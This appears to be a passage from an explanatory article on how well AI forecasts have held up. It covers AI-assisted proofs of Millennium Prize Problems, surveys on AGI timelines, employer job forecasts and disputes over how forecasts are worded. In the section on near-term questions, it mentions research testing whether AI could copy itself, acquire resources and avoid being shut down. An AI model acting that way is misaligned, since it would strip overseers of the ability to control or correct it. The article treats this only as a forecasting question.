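### Mathematics, expected in 2054

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey's examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

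LEAP's experts were more optimistic. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with a new idea.

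Companies and mathematicians have since announced AI-assisted results on three of the seven problems. Other people have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than the rest.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would mean that the equations had broken down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its system had proved that this can happen. The company released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

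Three days later the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", though it would not rush its review. But in October Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the written paper don't match, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

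OpenAI's fluid is also pushed by an outside force, which Clay's wording allows. Scientific American explains that many experts think of the problem as having no such force, so some may say OpenAI found a loophole. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed the result without an outside force. Nobody can fully check their 79-page paper until they release a missing file of numerical data, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

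OpenAI said in October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company hasn't published the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders can't evaluate the claim. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof.

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 a rule that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, written with Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

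1. Experts had confirmed that the statement in Lean's mathematical library really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools found that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several separate programs, some by third parties, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because a computer can verify a proof that is correct but proves the wrong theorem. Together, the checks make an error very unlikely, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%. But nobody has yet read the whole proof, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude worked out (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*). Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude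 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

If a verified proof counts, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected to wait almost thirty years for something that took less than two. But if a forecast requires Clay's recognition, even a paper published today couldn't qualify before December 2028, because Clay has a two-year wait. On that criterion, Mayland's 2% chance by 2027 looks excellent, and so does the 7% that Todd now calls "woefully off".

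A forecast's wording also determines how much human help is allowed. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and he says Claude then "far outpaced" him. This satisfies a forecast worded "AI substantially assists", but a stricter forecaster could reasonably refuse to call it "AI solves".

The mathematical results are good evidence that experts can be wrong by decades about when AI will be able to do work that computers can easily check. They are much less useful for estimating when AI will run a hospital, and it would be a mistake to expect similar surprises in fields that have no equivalent of Lean, such as drugs and new materials.

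### Too slow on AI, about right on the economy

Since 2024, forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have mostly been too low, while forecasts of little change in jobs and growth have been accurate. Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress. He estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress, though this varies by forecaster and year. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too high, and *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast overall. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue rate at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

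The correct forecasts about the economy deserve less credit than they seem to. Employment and growth rarely change much in 18 months, so a forecast of no change would have done just as well. Most people who expected large effects by 2030 didn't expect them by 2026. The small changes so far are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but they barely help us choose between Narayanan's views and Kokotajlo's.

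The misses on ability are also less independent than they look in a long list. The superforecasters gave the four AI results in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, and all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the four were unrelated, the chance of all of them happening would be the product of those numbers, about one in 32,000, and a miss that large would probably be reason to distrust the superforecasters on AI. If they were so closely linked that the least likely never happened without the other three, the chance would be 2.3%, or one in 43, which would make the miss bad but believable.

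Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much linked results are worth. If n results all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With six results and a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the answer is 1.2. LEAP's early failures are therefore closer to one large miss than to five or six separate ones, and Todd's explanation fits this, since most of his errors came from doubting that the faster trend would last.

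Forecasters can learn from one large miss, but many have already adjusted, so they shouldn't automatically double every forecast. Todd thinks his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025, so adjusting them again would risk overshooting.

### What forecasters expect now

The forecasts still open use several definitions of advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI Impacts asked researchers two versions of the question in a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Metaculus runs two AGI questions, each with about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters, and the Metaculus dates below come from its July 2026 list.

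Employers have a different view. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December, draws on a survey of more than 1,500 companies about jobs up to 2032.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | Three companies with at most five full-time staff are each worth $10 billion | 5% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 |
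| LEAP, median expert | People use generative AI in this share of US working hours | 18% in 2030 |
| LEAP, median expert | Adults use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day | 15% in 2030, up from 6% |
| LEAP, median expert | The world's largest class of data centres reaches this capacity | 92 gigawatts in 2030, up from 36 in 2024 |
| LEAP, median expert | AI is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
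| 2022 tournament | The philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists | By 2030: 1% (superforecasters), 9% (specialists) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system can pass for a person in a text chat, do well in a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
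| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a harder conversation test, does well on expert questions and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| World Economic Forum, employers | Jobs that AI creates worldwide, minus jobs it displaces | About +0.4 million by 2032 |

LEAP's forecast for working hours, 18% at the end of 2030, already looks low. The share was 5.7% in August 2025 and would have to grow by only about 24% a year to meet the forecast. If it kept growing as fast as it did in the nine months before that August, it would reach 18% in spring 2028. That growth rate is uncertain, because the figure for the start of those nine months, 4.1%, is the midpoint of an estimate that runs from 1.6% to 6.6%.

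The panel may also have based its forecasts on the wrong starting figure. Murphy and colleagues had shown the experts 2%, which came from an older version of the research. An expert who expected the share to grow ninefold would have answered 18%, but ninefold growth from 4.1% gives 37%.

#### What employers think AI will do to jobs

The World Economic Forum's figure of 0.4 million is the expected net gain in jobs from AI. The Business Times' *AI to create millions of jobs; workers whose roles disappear may struggle* reports about 19 million jobs created and 18 million lost. If employers have underestimated the losses by just 3%, AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether AI will add or remove jobs overall.

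The gross figures are more useful. Antena 3's *128 de milioane de locuri de muncă vor dispărea până în 2032* reports that the analysis covers about 1.48 billion workers, so employers expect AI to displace roughly 1.2% of those jobs in five years. Both gross figures have nearly doubled since the previous report in 2025. Employers expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million losses from all causes, including population growth and the energy transition. Cashiers would lose the most jobs, about 11 million.

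These are employers' expectations rather than forecasts with probabilities. The companies answered between May and September 2026. All have at least 500 staff, and the analysis leaves out small firms and informal work. Managers can report their own company's plans fairly well, but they can't know about a competitor that doesn't exist yet or an AI agent that goes on sale in 2029.

### When forecasters disagree only about words

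The same AI Impacts survey produced two dates 69 years apart, the earlier for automating every task (such as writing a contract) and the later for automating every occupation (such as being a lawyer). Researchers evidently treated these as different questions, although automating every task would seem to automate every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Some may have thought that a whole job requires judgement and trust that no list of tasks includes. Others probably imagined something harder when they read the word "occupation".

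The two Metaculus dates for AGI, 2028 and 2032, differ partly because the question with the later date requires a robot that can assemble a model car. A forecaster who expects software to improve much faster than robots could agree with both dates, so they are not rival predictions.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do all white-collar work. LEAP's median expert expects AI to beat strong professionals at all non-physical work in 2050. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The two definitions aren't identical, but no plausible difference in wording explains a gap of more than twenty years. The forecasters disagree mostly about how strongly AI will speed up its own development.

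Forecasts of that kind can also change quickly. In August Lifland and colleagues gave their median dates for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo said November 2027, Halstead said January 2029, and Lifland said January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until at least October 2070. Three months later, all of them thought that even a superhuman researcher would probably exist in 2027, which makes Lifland's date at least two years earlier.

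Their simplest model shows why the dates are so sensitive. It assumes that AI makes programmers U times as fast, and that U − 1 doubles every D months until U reaches the level of an automated coder, U*:

months to wait = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's August estimates were 2 for U, five months for D and 20 for U*. They give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR had measured, the wait would be 33 months, ending in May 2029. Keeping U at 2 but using a doubling time of 3.6 months, based on Anthropic's staff surveys, gives November 2027. Nobody has measured U or D well, so people who agree on the method can reasonably choose dates 18 months apart.

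#### The trouble with LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP also asked about the general state of AI at the end of 2030, a question that has drawn strong criticism. The panellists had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, much as in the economists' survey. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

Critics first objected that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can do half of the day-long freelance programming jobs and plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected almost no progress had no option that described her view. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists had thought that the slow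 scenario had already happened. Both points are fair, but they suggest that people read the same description very differently.

The second objection was more serious. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who thought there was a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the objection and changed the wording of its results in December 2025. The 23% is therefore not the experts' probability of rapid progress.

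### Can near-term questions settle the argument?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether AI sceptics and people worried about AI expected different things in the next few years. If they did, events would eventually show who was right. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

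The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would rate the risk if it did or didn't happen. One of the best questions was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Even so, learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side changed its mind much during the study. Agreement is difficult because the sceptics' estimate of the risk is so low that a tenfold increase would raise it to only 1.2%.

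In the 2022 tournament, too, the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the others. Someone who is right about benchmarks in 2027 may have no special insight into 2100, so a good short-range record isn't a reason to trust their long-range predictions.

The study had only 22 participants, too few to prove that no dividing question exists, and they were arguing about catastrophe by 2100. Disputes about AI's abilities in the next few years are easier to test. People who expect fast change and those who don't already give different answers to several questions that will be settled by the end of 2028.

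| Open question | Faster view | Slower view |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028? | AI Futures Project: 35–65% | LEAP's median expert expects something similar in 2050 |
| Will a superhuman AI researcher exist by the end of 2027? | AI Futures Project: more likely than not | Narayanan and Kapoor think the most capable AI will need long experience outside the laboratory |
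| In what share of US working hours will people use generative AI in 2027? | Todd: 12% | About 9%, if the share grows steadily to LEAP's 18% in 2030 |
| What share of US ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2027? | LEAP's median expert: 7.3% | Mayland: 2.2% |
| Will people with AI build enormously valuable companies almost alone? | The economist Tyler Cowen: companies of two or three people worth $1 billion by about spring 2028 | LEAP's median expert: a 5% chance of three tiny companies worth $10 billion each by the end of 2027 |

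The forecasts in the last row only partly disagree, because LEAP's threshold is ten times Cowen's. A single company worth $2 billion with three staff would prove him right without contradicting the panel. The first two rows are much better tests, although someone will have to define "all white-collar work".

We will learn much more from the first question if the answer is yes. Suppose a sceptic gives such AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2028, and another forecaster gives it 35%. If it arrives, the result favours the other forecaster by a factor of 17. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.5, because the other forecaster had given that outcome a 65% chance. Even if the other forecaster had given such AI a 65% chance of arriving, the factor in the sceptic's favour would be only 2.8. If such AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, people should therefore be somewhat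 less confident in the fast view, but it would take several such years to refute it.
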